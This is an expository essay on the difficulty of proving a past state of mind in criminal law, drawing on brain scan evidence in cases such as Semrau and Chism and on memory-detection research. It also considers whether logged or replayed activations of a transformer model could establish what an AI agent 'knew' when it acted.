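# The Retrospective Mental State Problem and Logged AI Activations

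## Mental states in criminal law, brain scans and model activations

The retrospective mental state problem is the difficulty of establishing a past state of mind from a later examination. It arises mainly in criminal law, where guilt usually depends on what a defendant intended or knew at the time of the offense, but any examination happens afterwards, often years later.

The prosecution of Lorne Semrau, a psychologist in Tennessee, is a simple example of this. Semrau owned two companies that contracted with psychiatrists to treat nursing home patients. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Amended Report and Recommendation* (2010), prosecutors alleged that between 1999 and 2005 he had his staff replace the billing codes that the psychiatrists had circled with a code that paid more, producing about $3 million in fraudulent bills. Semrau denied any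 intent to defraud, saying that the codes were confusing and that he had followed guidance from the insurers that processed the claims. Around December 2009, his lawyer approached Steven Laken, whose company Cephos sold lie detection by functional MRI, a scan that tracks blood flow in the brain. Laken scanned Semrau while asking, among other things, whether he had billed the higher code "to cheat or defraud Medicare". The trial court excluded the result, and the appeal court upheld that decision, according to Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012).

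Semrau sent the bills between 1999 and 2005, and the scan took place about four years after the last one. The jury had to decide what he intended when he billed. The scanner measured his brain activity while he answered questions about the billing, so even a flawless lie detector would have shown only that he believed his own account at the time of the scan. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for judges, calls this general difficulty the time machine problem.

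With an AI model, unlike with Semrau, the developer can copy the numbers the model computes as it acts, or compute them again afterwards. If the problem with Semrau's scan is that it came late, such a record seems to solve it. To judge whether it does, it helps to know what a court must decide about a defendant's mind, what brain scans measure, and what the numbers inside a model are.

### The act and the mental state

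A crime normally has two parts, an act and an accompanying mental state, which lawyers call mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind". The most influential American statement of both is the Model Penal Code, a template for state legislatures that the American Law Institute issued in 1962. UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* reproduces the text, which defines an act as any bodily movement. Liability, however, requires conduct that includes a voluntary act or a failure to do something the person was physically able to do. Convulsions and movements during sleep do not count as voluntary.

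The two parts have to coincide. vLex's *§ 15.02 Temporal Concurrence* gives the example of a woman who plans to kill a man, never gets the chance, gives up the idea and befriends him. Later, while they are hunting together, she kills him by accident, without any carelessness. She is not guilty of criminal homicide, because she no longer had the intent when she killed him. The interval can be much shorter. McKee's *Concurrence* borrows the case of a man who enters a mountain cabin to escape a blizzard, sees valuables inside and decides to take them. If burglary means breaking in with the intention of committing a felony, he is not a burglar, because he formed the intention after he entered. An examiner who wanted to settle that case from the man's brain would have to distinguish, months later, between two states of mind that occurred a few minutes apart.

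Courts apply the rule somewhat flexibly. Criminal Law Notebook's *Actus Reus and Mens Rea* explains that Canada's Supreme Court held in *Cooper* (1993) that act and intent need only overlap at some point, and that a court may treat a series of acts as one continuous transaction. In *Connecting Mens Rea and Actus Reus*, Sugarman (2026) argues that overlap in time is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient, because the test is whether the mental state causes the act in the right way. If Sugarman is right, a record that places an intention at the moment of the act is not enough, because it must still be proved that the intention produced the act.

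The Code recognizes four levels of mens rea: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Most states use this classification, according to The ALI Adviser, the institute's own site. A hypothetical case similar to Semrau shows how the levels differ. A clinic owner signs a batch of claims with a billing code that pays more than the work was worth, and Medicare overpays.

She acts *purposely* if the overpayment is her "conscious object", meaning that she chose the code to get the money. She acts *knowingly* if she chose it for another reason, such as saving her staff the trouble of sorting the claims, but is aware that overpayment is practically certain to follow. She acts *recklessly* if a colleague has warned her that the code may be wrong and she signs anyway, aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Ignoring that risk must also depart grossly from how a law-abiding person would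 behave. She acts *negligently* if she doesn't notice the risk but a reasonable person in her place would have. Here too the Code requires a gross departure from ordinary care.

The claims, the signature and the loss are the same in all four versions. Only the owner's mental state differs, and that difference may determine whether the owner gets a long sentence, a short one or none. Proof of a higher level also satisfies a lower one, and where a statute names no level, the Code requires at least recklessness. The Code also treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. Semrau's charge required mental states at the top of the scale. The government had to show that he knowingly devised a scheme and acted with intent to defraud, so carelessness about the billing codes would not have been enough to convict him.

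Negligence differs from the other three levels of mental state, which require the defendant to have had a goal or an awareness. It requires that the defendant was unaware of a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Even a perfect record of the defendant's thoughts could show only that this awareness was absent.

### Sanity at the time of the act

Insanity is a separate question from mens rea, although people writing about brain scans often confuse the two. The prosecution must normally prove mens rea. The insanity defense concerns whether the defendant was able, at the time of the act, to understand what they were doing or to tell right from wrong. *Re-wiring Guilt*, a paper on neuroscience and punishment, describes the plea in roughly those terms. A man who kills a neighbor because he believes that God has ordered it kills purposely, in the Code's sense, but may still be legally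 insane.

Defendants have long offered brain scans as evidence of their mental state at the time of an alleged crime. In *People v. Weinstein* (Carruthers, 1992), prosecutors accused Herbert Weinstein, a New York man, of strangling his wife on January 7, 1991, and throwing her body from a twelfth-floor window. The defense argued that he lacked criminal responsibility because of mental disease or defect, and its evidence included PET scans taken after the indictment, according to the text of the opinion on Casemine. In *Commonwealth v. Chism*, a 2025 Massachusetts decision described in Stanford Law School's *Neuroimaging Evidence in Criminal Cases*, the defense offered a structural scan for a similar purpose. Experts can also testify about past sanity without a scan. *Ruling sets up potential battle of experts in trial of man accused* (Keays, 2026) reports that a Vermont judge refused to block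 a prosecution expert from testifying about whether Jason Eaton was sane when, as the state alleges, he shot Palestinian students in Burlington.

Diminished capacity lies between the two questions. It is the argument that a mental disorder short of insanity kept the defendant from forming the required mens rea. States disagree about whether to accept it. The Michigan Supreme Court has revived the defense, overturning 25 years of precedent, according to Law360's *Balancing The Scales*. Wright notes in *Mich., NJ Rulings Show Evolving Law On Diminished Capacity* that even states that accept the defense may have different rules for litigating it.

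All of these inquiries concern the moment of the act, but delay makes some harder than others. A late examination is more useful for assessing insanity than mens rea, because a lasting illness that a psychiatrist finds in March may well have been present in January, while the clinic owner's intention may have lasted only as long as it took her to sign. Even for insanity, a late examination supports only an inference.

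### What the scans measure

Three kinds of scan matter here, and they measure quite different things. The descriptions that follow rely on the National Academies.

Structural MRI produces a detailed image of soft tissue. A strong magnet lines up the nuclei of hydrogen atoms, most of them in the body's water, and a radio pulse knocks them out of line. As the nuclei realign, they give off a signal whose strength at each point depends partly on how much water is there. The image can show a tumor or a shrunken brain region, but it contains no information about what the person was thinking during the scan or at any other time.

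Functional MRI uses the same machine to track changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a region become more active, more fresh blood flows to it, and the ratio of oxygen-rich to oxygen-poor hemoglobin rises over several seconds. The scanner detects that rise, so it measures neural activity indirectly and with a delay. Software divides the brain into cubes of a few cubic millimeters, and each reading reflects thousands or millions of neurons. Because the change is small and noisy, researchers repeat a task many times and compare the signal with the signal during another task. The result is a difference between two conditions that both take place inside the scanner, so it cannot show a defendant's brain activity at the time of the offense.

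PET measures metabolism. The person receives a radioactive tracer, commonly a form of glucose carrying the isotope fluorine-18, which collects over about an hour where cells are using the most sugar. The isotope has a half-life of 110 minutes and emits positrons as it decays. Each positron meets an electron almost at once, and the pair turns into two photons that travel in opposite directions. A ring of detectors records the photons, whose paths show where the decay happened. The resulting image shows which regions use unusually much or little glucose, which helps doctors find damage from a stroke or Alzheimer's disease. Because the image combines activity over a stretch of time, it cannot isolate a single decision.

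Courts have been more willing to hear evidence from some kinds of brain scan than others. Moriarty (2026), in *Off-Label Neuroimaging*, finds that judges often admit PET scans in criminal cases to explain diminished responsibility, though there is little agreement that the scans are reliable for that purpose. Functional MRI has been used at least once to argue for a lighter sentence. The National Academies describe testimony about a functional scan in the 2009 penalty phase of an Illinois murder case, where the defense used it to argue that Brian Dugan was a psychopath and deserved a lesser sentence. The case is an exception to Moriarty's statement that functional MRI has come to court only in failed attempts at lie detection.

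*Law, Responsibility, and the Brain*, a 2007 paper, claims that functional brain imaging cannot show what a person was thinking at the time of an act, and cannot reliably show what the person is thinking even during the scan. Scanning during the act would remove the delay, but it would still leave the problem of inferring a mental state from a physical measurement. The paper compares the images to the lights of towns seen from an airplane at night, which show where the towns and roads are but very little about the people who live there.

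### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Ideally, a neuroscientist would record the activity of every one of the brain's 100 billion or so neurons at every moment. No existing method comes close. Electrode arrays in living brain tissue reach about a hundred sites, according to the National Academies, and require neurosurgery. Making the equivalent measurement in a language model is ordinary engineering.

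Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each one. A vector is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. These running totals, one vector per token, are called the residual stream.

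Inside a typical layer there are two steps. In the first, attention, the model gathers information from the vectors of earlier tokens. In the second, a small network processes each token's vector by itself. Leaving out some rescaling, if *x* is a token's vector on entering the layer, then

*y* = *x* + attention(*x* and the vectors of earlier tokens)

*z* = *y* + network(*y*)

and *z* goes on to the next layer. Take the sentence "The clinic billed Medicare and it paid." At the token "it", attention in some layer may bring over information from "Medicare", and from then on the vector at "it" carries something about who did the paying. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and the process starts over for the next token.

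The weights are the numbers that determine how each of these steps works, including what attention selects and what the small network computes. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they stay the same whatever the text. The activations are the numbers that the steps produce for a particular text, including the residual stream. A model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers has billions of weights, and each token produces about 131,000 numbers in the residual stream alone, one vector per layer. The software normally discards the activations when a session ends.

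Weights are loosely comparable to the anatomy of a brain, and activations to its activity. The comparison fails on precision, because functional MRI gives a delayed average over huge numbers of cells, while a copy of the activations contains the exact numbers the model used to compute its next word.

### Occurrent and dispositional states

Philosophers divide mental states in a way that lines up with this. An occurrent state is active at a given moment, such as a judgment that someone is now making. A dispositional state is one a person holds while it is inactive. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of believing that Paris is the capital of France, which a person goes on believing while asleep. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network the activations would encode occurrent states and the weights dispositional ones. (He also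 has a name, thought logging, for the goal of recording an AI system's relevant attitudes over time.)

The suggestion, made in two brief parentheses, is rough. Suppose a model reads at the start of a long session that a billing code is out of date, and uses that code many pages later. Training never put this fact into the weights, and the fact may play no part in the computation when the model chooses the code. It is still in the transcript, the full text that the model has received and produced, and in activations at earlier tokens that attention can still reach. This looks like a dispositional state that the weights do not hold.

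The Code's wording for the top three levels, such as "conscious object" and "aware", suggests that they involve occurrent states, but its definition of knowledge leaves some cases unsettled. Suppose the clinic owner learned the correct code on a course last year but isn't thinking about it as she signs. Most people would say that she knows the correct code, but it is harder to say whether she is "aware" that her claim is false. The answer affects where an investigator should look, because a copy of the activations from the moment of signing might contain no trace of a fact that is stored in the weights.

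People also disagree about whether AI systems have minds. Chalmers avoids part of that dispute by using mental terms in a less demanding sense. A thermostat plausibly represents the temperature and has a target for it, whether or not it has a mind, and a model can have goals and represent the world in the same sense. The Code defines "person" to include human beings and, where relevant, corporations, and does not mention machines. Talking about an AI model's knowledge or intent therefore applies legal categories to something they were not written for. An investigator can still have good reason to ask whether a billing agent that chose the wrong billing code represented it as wrong at the time.

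For that agent, unlike for Semrau, evidence from the moment of choice can exist. The operator may have kept an activation log, a copy of the activations made while the model was running. If not, an engineer may be able to recover the activations by replay, which means running the stored transcript through the same weights again. If a record made at the time is complete and authentic, it removes one part of the retrospective mental state problem, the gap between the date of the act and the date of the measurement, but someone still has to determine whether the record shows an intention.

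## Why a brain scan at trial cannot show the state of mind at the offense

Since 2008, according to the National Academies, lawyers in steadily growing numbers have tried to use brain evidence on questions of criminal responsibility. When a lawyer offers a scan to show what a defendant was thinking, the main objection comes down to four premises:

1. The jury has to decide what the defendant's state of mind was when the crime took place.
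2. A scan made for trial measures the defendant's brain at a later date.
3. Brain activity changes from moment to moment, and depends on what the person is doing.
4. Nobody has a tested rule for working back from the later measurement to the earlier state of mind.

If all four are true, the scan cannot show the state of mind at the offense.

Mens rea has to accompany the act, and *What Neuroscience Can and Cannot Answer* (Choi, 2017) points out that people don't wear brain scanners in daily life, so a scan for trial comes after the state of mind it is meant to show. A late measurement can still be useful. A coroner who takes a body's temperature in the morning can estimate when the person died the night before, because bodies cool in a fairly predictable way. The argument against scans therefore depends on whether neuroscientists have a comparable rule for inferring an earlier state of mind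 from a later scan.

### The interval and the task

Teneille Brown, a lawyer, and Emily Murphy, a neuroscientist, named two of the obstacles. One is "time travel," Murphy's term for the time between the crime and the examination, which she used in *Through a Scanner Darkly*, a talk to law students in Cleveland (Brown and Murphy, 2009). In six months, a defendant can have a change of heart or rehearse a story, the brain can change significantly, and a mental illness can go into remission or get worse.

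A scan taken after the crime can mislead in either side's favor. Vitacco, Gottfried and colleagues (2019), in *The Limited Relevance of Neuroimaging in Insanity Evaluations*, distinguish decay from regeneration. If a defendant's brain has deteriorated since the crime, the scan may show a dysfunction that was absent at the time and help to excuse someone who was well. If the brain has recovered, the scan may look healthy and help to convict someone who was ill. An examiner who has only the later scan cannot tell whether the brain has changed in either way.

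Murphy's other term, "ecological validity", is how closely laboratory conditions resemble the outside conditions a researcher wants to learn about. A person in a scanner has to lie very still in a tight space, with their head in a frame, and cooperate with the examiner's task. Murphy thought it silly to suppose that this resembles committing a crime. The defendant may also spoil the measurement by thinking about something else, such as a pink elephant. Choi raises the same problem about a test in which the examiner tells the person to do nothing for two minutes.

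A functional image shows how the brain responds to a task, so an examiner looking for an intention would need a task that brings the same intention about again. This would be a problem even if the police had a scanner at the crime scene. Murphy doubted that researchers would soon agree on such a task, because mens rea is a legal term that neuroscientists don't use in their experiments. Brown's law review article *Through a scanner darkly*, which the talk presented before publication, also lists research ethics as an obstacle, presumably because no ethics board would let a researcher reproduce a stabbing.

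To find a rule like the coroner's, researchers would have to scan people while they held a known intention, scan them again months later, and show that the later scans differed according to what each person had intended. Vitacco and colleagues found no published evidence that imaging can do even the easier task of telling defendants whom courts found insane from those who pleaded insanity and lost. They also found no study of imaging's error rate in insanity cases. They conclude that no current method can establish a person's past culpability from a scan.

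Expert witnesses sometimes concede that a brain scan cannot show a defendant's state of mind at the offense. Quimbee's *People v. Bowman*, a summary of a California case, describes the testimony of Arthur Kowell, a neurologist who had examined the defendant, in part with a PET scan. Kowell acknowledged that the results could not be extrapolated even to the days just before or after the scan.

### The Savinon case

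A scan helps a jury decide what a defendant intended only if it would probably have looked different had the defendant intended something else. The scan in Brown and Murphy's example, a prosecution in Monterey County, California, does not meet that condition.

Francisco Savinon had lost his job and his long-term girlfriend, and decided to kill himself. According to Brown, he testified that while he sat in his car breathing exhaust fumes, he remembered how often he and his girlfriend had talked about being happy if they could only be alone. He took this to mean that she wanted to die with him. He drove to her building in another car, waited for her to come out, and took her at knifepoint to his apartment. When she struggled, he stabbed her at least twice. Then he taped her into the passenger seat and tried to poison them both with the exhaust. She talked him out of it. He made her promise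 not to say who had attacked her, bandaged her wounds, took her home, and brought her a phone so she could call 911.

Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty and not guilty by reason of insanity, claiming that major depression and carbon monoxide had left him unable to form the required intent. The defense planned to use testimony from his family and psychiatric experts, as well as SPECT images, which map blood flow in the brain with a radioactive tracer. William Klindt, who ran a brain-scanning clinic in San Jose, had made the images about five months after the attack, according to Brown's article, or six months, according to the talk.

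Brown says that doctors and scientists don't generally accept SPECT as a way to confirm depression. Even if the images did show depression, Savinon might have had the same depression on the day of the attack, or he might have become more depressed because he was facing trial for attempted murder. The carbon monoxide claim is harder for the defense because it concerned acute exposure. A scan five months later might show a lasting injury, but it couldn't show how confused he was on the day of the attack.

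Even an accurate scan of Savinon's depression on the day of the offense would not have shown whether he meant to kill her, because it would have looked much the same either way. Depressed people often form intentions, and Savinon himself testified that he had decided they would die together.

Brown and Murphy thought that the defendant's conduct was better evidence for the jury than the brain scan, and the victim had survived to describe it. He begged her not to tell the police who had attacked her, so he probably knew that he had done something wrong. This is also an inference from later evidence, but he spoke at most hours after the attack, and he was talking about the attack.

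They proposed that judges deal with such scans mainly under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of misleading the jury, substantially outweighs what the evidence can prove. They feared that jurors would mistake a colorful image for a photograph of the mind. The prosecutor in Savinon's case had the same worry. She had a written statement from an expert who rejected this use of SPECT, but her office couldn't afford to bring the expert to court.

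### *Commonwealth v. Chism*

The judge in Philip Chism's Massachusetts trial excluded a brain scan partly because it could not show his state of mind at the time of the offense. The state's Supreme Judicial Court upheld that decision in February 2025 (*Commonwealth vs. Philip Chism*).

On October 22, 2013, Chism, who was 14, followed his math teacher, Colleen Ritzer, into a bathroom at Danvers High School and killed her. The main issue at his trial was whether he was criminally responsible. Richard Dudley, the main defense psychiatrist, testified that Chism was in a psychotic episode and obeying voices. Robert Kinscherff, a psychologist testifying for the prosecution, found no mental disease or defect.

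The defense also had structural MRI scans that a Boston hospital took in September 2015, about 23 months after the killing. Ruben Gur, a brain-imaging researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, used them to measure the volumes of regions of Chism's brain. He first compared these with the volumes in 190 healthy adults and reported abnormalities consistent with schizophrenia or traumatic brain injury. During the trial he made what he called a more valid comparison, with 61 healthy adolescents aged 15 to 17, and found abnormalities in more regions. The defense wanted the jury to hear that the reduced volumes were consistent with schizophrenia and were "likely present at age fourteen".

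Judge David Lowy held a hearing without the jury. Gur conceded that doctors diagnose schizophrenia from behavior. He didn't know whether anyone had followed the 61 adolescents to see if any later became ill. Theodore Satterthwaite, who had also analyzed the scans, testified that the pattern resembled what researchers often see in schizophrenia, but that doctors don't use such measurements in practice. He said a group of 61 was large for a research study but still limited his ability to detect abnormalities. He also said the brain goes through "a lot of volumetric changes" as it develops, which made it harder to claim that a scan at 16 showed what Chism's brain was like at 14.

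After the hearing, the defense offered only Satterthwaite's testimony, and Lowy excluded it. He said a scan from 2015 could prove very little about Chism's mental state in October 2013. Nobody in the comparison group was as young as Chism had been when he killed Ritzer, and nobody had checked whether any of them later developed a brain disorder. Lowy also thought jurors would take "consistent with schizophrenia" to mean "has schizophrenia", a diagnosis that a scan cannot establish. He concluded that the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed any slight value the evidence had.

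After the prosecution suggested that Chism was faking his symptoms, the defense tried again to introduce the scans, arguing that they were evidence of a real illness. Lowy refused, noting that a person can be ill and still exaggerate. He said of Gur, "I just don't believe him." The jury learned that Dudley had ordered brain scans and taken them into account, but not what they showed.

Lowy had also relied on a 2014 report from a conference at Emory University, where specialists from several fields tried to agree on the ethical use of brain images in testimony. The passage the court quotes calls it "problematic" to scan a defendant to learn about their state of mind during an earlier crime. Looking back makes it especially hard to say that a particular finding caused anything. The report adds that current methods cannot readily determine whether a defendant knew right from wrong or had criminal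 intent at the time, and that measurements of neural systems are inherently hard to translate into human behavior.

The Supreme Judicial Court affirmed, holding only that Lowy had acted within his discretion when he found that the testimony's unfair prejudice outweighed its value. It did not decide whether the brain measurements met the state's reliability standard for expert evidence. Another judge might therefore admit a scan taken long after the offense in a different case, for instance one with an adult defendant and a better comparison group.

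Only some of the objections to Chism's scan concern delay. A scan on the afternoon of the killing would have removed the doubt about how his brain had changed between 14 and 16, but reduced volume still would not have established a diagnosis. Kinscherff testified that such reductions also occur in normal aging and in many other conditions. Even a firm diagnosis of schizophrenia would have left open whether Chism was psychotic when he entered the bathroom.

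The trial also included evidence recorded at the time of the killing. The school had more than a hundred motion-activated cameras, and both sides' experts studied the recordings. Dudley saw disorganized thinking in the way Chism walked around the school covered in blood, in view of the cameras. Kinscherff saw efforts to avoid detection, and he saw planning because Chism had brought gloves and a box cutter. The two experts drew opposite conclusions about his state of mind from the same recordings.

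### If scans are late, so are interviews

The best reply to Choi and Vitacco's argument about time comes from Scarpazza, Miolla and colleagues (2021), who want courts to use more neuroscience. In *Translational Application of a Neuro-Scientific Multi-Modal Approach Into Forensic Psychiatric Evaluation*, they argue that a psychiatrist who interviews a defendant a year after the crime is also a year late, and that psychiatric symptoms can change quickly, on their own or because of treatment. On this reasoning, a delay that disqualifies the scan should also disqualify the interview.

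They add that interviews aren't very reliable anyway, citing a meta-analysis that put expert agreement about a defendant's sanity at 0.41, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Their opponents don't really deny this. Vitacco and colleagues cite a study of 165 defendants, each with up to three independent evaluations, in which the evaluators were unanimous only 55% of the time.

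This is a good answer to anyone who would exclude scans merely because they are late. Murphy granted in her talk that courts infer past mental states from a person's present condition all the time. But an interviewer can ask the defendant about the day of the crime and check the answers against witnesses and police records. The answers may be false, but they are at least about the right day. The volume of a brain region isn't about any particular day. (Whether a scan could detect a defendant's memory of the crime is a separate question.)

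The two groups also disagree about whether imaging adds anything to interviews and records. Vitacco and colleagues say that no published study has shown that it does. Scarpazza and colleagues call this kind of criticism "simply untrue" and point to cases in which scans helped to settle a diagnosis. One of their examples is John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan in 1981. His scans showed enlarged ventricles (fluid-filled spaces in the brain), which they take as support for a diagnosis of schizophrenia rather than personality disorder. But according to Vitacco and colleagues, the prosecution's experts at his trial called the same scans normal. A few cases in which a scan seemed to help are also weaker evidence than the controlled comparison that Vitacco and colleagues want.

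Scarpazza and colleagues make a stronger case about gross brain structure. They say a brain is very unlikely to change in a clinically significant way over a few months without a stroke, head injury, tumor or something similar. If a defendant has unusually little gray matter in the orbitofrontal region, which lies behind the eyes and helps control impulses, it hardly matters that the scan took place a year after the crime. A major injury in the meantime would appear in the records, especially if the defendant was in custody. They concede that stress and long imprisonment might alter the brain, and that nobody has established by how much.

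The reply works well for a 50-year-old man scanned six months after his arrest, but less well for Chism, whose brain had 23 months to change during adolescence.

### Stable responses and momentary states

Scarpazza and colleagues extend their claim to functional scans. They say that without drugs or illness, a person's brain responds to a given task in a "relatively stable" way over time, but they give no figure. This is a claim about test-retest reliability, which researchers measure by scanning the same people twice on the same task and checking whether those with strong responses the first time have them again.

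Results from a single person call for caution because the signal is so small and noisy. Murphy showed her audience individual results from nine people doing the same memory task, and hardly any of them looked like the average of the nine. Her example compares different people rather than one person on different dates, but it shows the risk of reading one person's scan against a group.

Even a perfectly reliable brain scan wouldn't show what a defendant intended at the time of the crime. It would show that the defendant's brain responds to a particular task in March as it did in January, but not that the defendant was doing anything like that task during the crime. Similarly, a runner may cover 100 meters in almost the same time every month, but that is no evidence that she was running on the night of a murder.

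Inferring intentions from a scan taken after an offense is difficult because brain features stable enough to be assumed present at the time of the offense are also present on ordinary days. Herbert Weinstein, who killed his wife in 1991, had a large cyst in his brain. Vitacco and colleagues note that he was never again reported to have been violent, although the cyst was still there. Even if the cyst played some part in the killing, its presence alone can't explain why he killed on that day and not on others.

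The Italian case of Gianfranco Stevanin illustrates the same point. Frangi, Schincariol and colleagues (2025), in *Under‐Interpretation of Neuroimaging Data in Insanity Assessment*, recount that he injured his frontal lobe in a car accident as a teenager and was later accused of killing women during extreme sexual acts. His lawyer argued that the injury left him unable to stop once he had begun. The damage predated the killings by years, so the date of the scan didn't matter. The first court found him insane, but evidence about his behavior changed the outcome on appeal. The prosecutor showed that Stevanin had done the same things with his girlfriend and had always stopped in time, and Stevanin received a life sentence. Frangi and colleagues call this incontrovertible proof that he could control himself. That seems too strong, since a person may be able to stop on some occasions and not on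 others.

### The orbitofrontal tumor

Perhaps the strongest case for explaining behavior from brain scans is one that the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow published in 2003. According to the University of Virginia, where they worked, a 40-year-old man developed sudden and uncontrollable pedophilia, and doctors found an egg-sized tumor in his right orbitofrontal cortex. The man, a schoolteacher, did not remember having abnormal sexual urges for most of his life before he began collecting sex magazines in 2000, according to CBS News. His symptoms disappeared after surgeons removed the tumor and returned when it grew back.

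That sequence is much better evidence of a cause than a single image of an abnormal brain, because the behavior changed along with the tumor. Nobody could compare Weinstein's behavior with and without his cyst. Some doubt remains about exactly what the tumor did. Patrick Kelly, a neurosurgeon at New York University, told CBS News that he had never seen a tumor turn someone into a pedophile. Other researchers who have reviewed similar cases suspect a general loss of impulse control rather than a new sexual preference.

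The case also shows how much the date of a scan can matter. An examiner would have seen a tumor the size of an egg before the operation but no tumor afterwards, and might then have concluded that nothing had been wrong. Scarpazza and colleagues describe a similar problem in another pedophilia case. The defense's consultants examined a man before surgeons removed a tumor at the base of his skull. The court's experts examined him only after the operation, missed symptoms that the consultants had seen, and concluded that he had been sane.

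Even when the timing fits, a tumor of this kind is evidence about self-control, not about knowledge or intent. Vitacco and colleagues point out that people whose pedophilic behavior is associated with tumors in this region can still understand that it is wrong. If the insanity test depends only on that understanding, the tumor may not help the defendant. It also does not show that the acts were unintentional, because a man who gives in to an urge usually means to do what he does.

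### What a late scan can support

A scan taken after the crime can support the claim that the defendant already had a lasting condition when it took place. The claim is strongest when the condition develops slowly or leaves a permanent mark and medical records rule out a later cause, as with an old frontal injury documented in a hospital record from before the crime. Reduced brain volume in a growing teenager is much weaker evidence. Vitacco and colleagues accept this limited use. Insanity requires a mental disease or defect, and a scan that shows long-standing brain damage can help establish one.

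An expert then has to connect the condition to the crime, and a scan can't do that alone. Frangi and colleagues, who think that courts sometimes make too little of brain images, still endorse four rules for using structural scans:

- There must be symptoms in the defendant's behavior, as well as an abnormality in the image.
- The crime itself doesn't count as one of those symptoms, since that would be circular.
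- An expert can't assume that an abnormality causes symptoms, because many don't.
- Nor can an expert infer an illness from the abnormality alone.

These rules leave most of the work to evidence about how the person behaved.

An expert cannot work back to a momentary intention in a comparable way. Suppose a scan of the clinic owner, taken a year after she signed the claims, shows old damage to her frontal lobes, and her colleagues remember years of careless decisions. An expert could reasonably testify that she was probably bad at weighing risks when she signed. That might make recklessness or negligence more plausible than deliberate fraud. But people who are bad at weighing risks also commit fraud, and the scan would look the same whether she chose the code for the money or never noticed that it was wrong.

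## Whether memory, or a scan during the offense, would settle the question

A scan made for trial comes too late to measure the defendant's state of mind during the offense, but it might detect a memory of the offense, since memories have some physical basis in the brain. If an examiner could read that memory, the delay might not matter. There would be no delay if the defendant had worn a scanner while committing the crime, though this scenario is so far only imaginary.

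### The BEOS test

In 2008 an Indian court convicted Aditi Sharma of killing her fiancé, Udit Bharati, relying in part on a brain test called the Brain Electrical Oscillations Signature (BEOS). *Evidence of memory from brain data* (Murphy and Rissman, 2020) describes the test. Sharma sat alone in a room, wearing a cap of electrodes, and listened silently to statements that followed the investigators' account of the murder, such as "I got arsenic from the shop". A computer analyzed the electrical activity under her scalp and reported that her brain held "experiential knowledge" of the events. Over the next six months, the same laboratory supplied evidence in two more murder convictions.

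Outsiders had little basis for judging how often BEOS is wrong. Two years after the verdict, Rissman, Greely and Wagner wrote in *Detecting individual memories through the neural decoding of memory states* (2010) that they knew of no peer-reviewed empirical paper describing the method. That year, India's Supreme Court ruled in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* that investigators may not give anyone a brain test of this kind without that person's consent.

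Researchers have published far more about tests that look for the P300, a rise in voltage between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after a person sees or hears something rare and meaningful. Suppose the police know that a burglar used a screwdriver with a green handle, and have kept this out of the news. The examiner shows the suspect a long series of tools that includes the screwdriver and one other tool for which the suspect has to press a special button. The rest are irrelevant. The tool that requires the button press should produce a large P300 in anybody, which confirms that the test is working. If the screwdriver also produces one, the examiner infers that the suspect recognizes it. Murphy and Rissman say that the reported accuracy of such tests often exceeds 90%. A U.S. court admitted P300 results as evidence in 2001.

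A test like this works only if the examiner already knows some detail of the crime and innocent people don't. That is hard to arrange, because an innocent woman whom the police accuse of poisoning her fiancé soon learns what they think happened. Recognizing a detail also doesn't show how a person came to know it. Murphy and Rissman discuss a 2015 mock-crime experiment in which researchers could not distinguish participants who had carried out the crime from those who had only planned it, or from innocent participants who knew the details.

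### Remembering a face and having seen it

Rissman, Greely and Wagner tested whether fMRI could detect individual memories, and whether it would detect the true ones. They had 16 people study a large set of faces. About an hour later, each person viewed 400 faces in the scanner, some from the set and some new. For each face, the person chose one of five answers, ranging from definitely recalling having studied it to high confidence that it was new. On average, participants were right 71% of the time.

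The researchers then trained a classifier on the pattern of brain activity that each face produced. A classifier is software that learns from labeled examples how to sort new ones. They scored it by the probability that it would correctly tell two randomly chosen brain patterns apart, one of each kind. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

Comparing old faces that people recognized with new faces that they called new, the classifier scored 0.83. This sounds like a working memory detector. But in those trials the person's impression was always correct, so the classifier could have been picking up either the impression or the truth. The researchers separated the two by holding one of them fixed:

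- When all the faces were old, the classifier scored 0.75 at telling those that people recognized from those they had forgotten. When all the faces were new, it scored 0.70 at telling those that people wrongly "recognized" from the rest.
- When people said "old" with low confidence, the classifier scored only 0.59 at telling whether they had really seen the face. When they said "new" with low confidence, it scored 0.51, which is no better than guessing.

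The classifier could tell fairly well whether people felt they remembered a face, but could hardly tell whether they had seen it. It would probably have trouble distinguishing a witness who correctly picks the burglar out of a lineup from one who sincerely picks the wrong man.

The second comparison covers only hesitant answers, because confident mistakes were too rare to analyze. On average, each person had a definite "recollection" of only 2.3 faces that were new. A court would worry most about those memories, and this experiment can't show whether they look different from true ones.

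The classifier also needed people's cooperation. Rissman and colleagues had seven more people look at old and new faces and judge only whether each was male or female. The classifier's score for telling old faces from new fell to 0.56, from 0.71 when the same people were trying to remember. According to the ABA Journal's *Millions have been invested in the emerging field of neurolaw*, a 2015 study found that with some coaching, people could deliberately obscure the brain patterns that go with remembering. Uncapher, Boyd-Meredith and colleagues (2015), in *Goal-directed modulation of neural memory patterns*, warn against concluding from high accuracy in the laboratory that the method is ready for forensic use.

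Memories from ordinary life give better results in one respect. Rissman, Chow and colleagues had students wear cameras around their necks for three weeks, then showed them pictures from their own and other people's cameras in a scanner. The ABA Journal reports that the classifier could tell the two apart more than 90% of the time. Anthony Wagner, who worked on both studies, told the magazine that other classifications failed or came close to chance. He also said that true and false memories of faces are so similar in the brain that the accuracy of telling them apart is "barely above chance".

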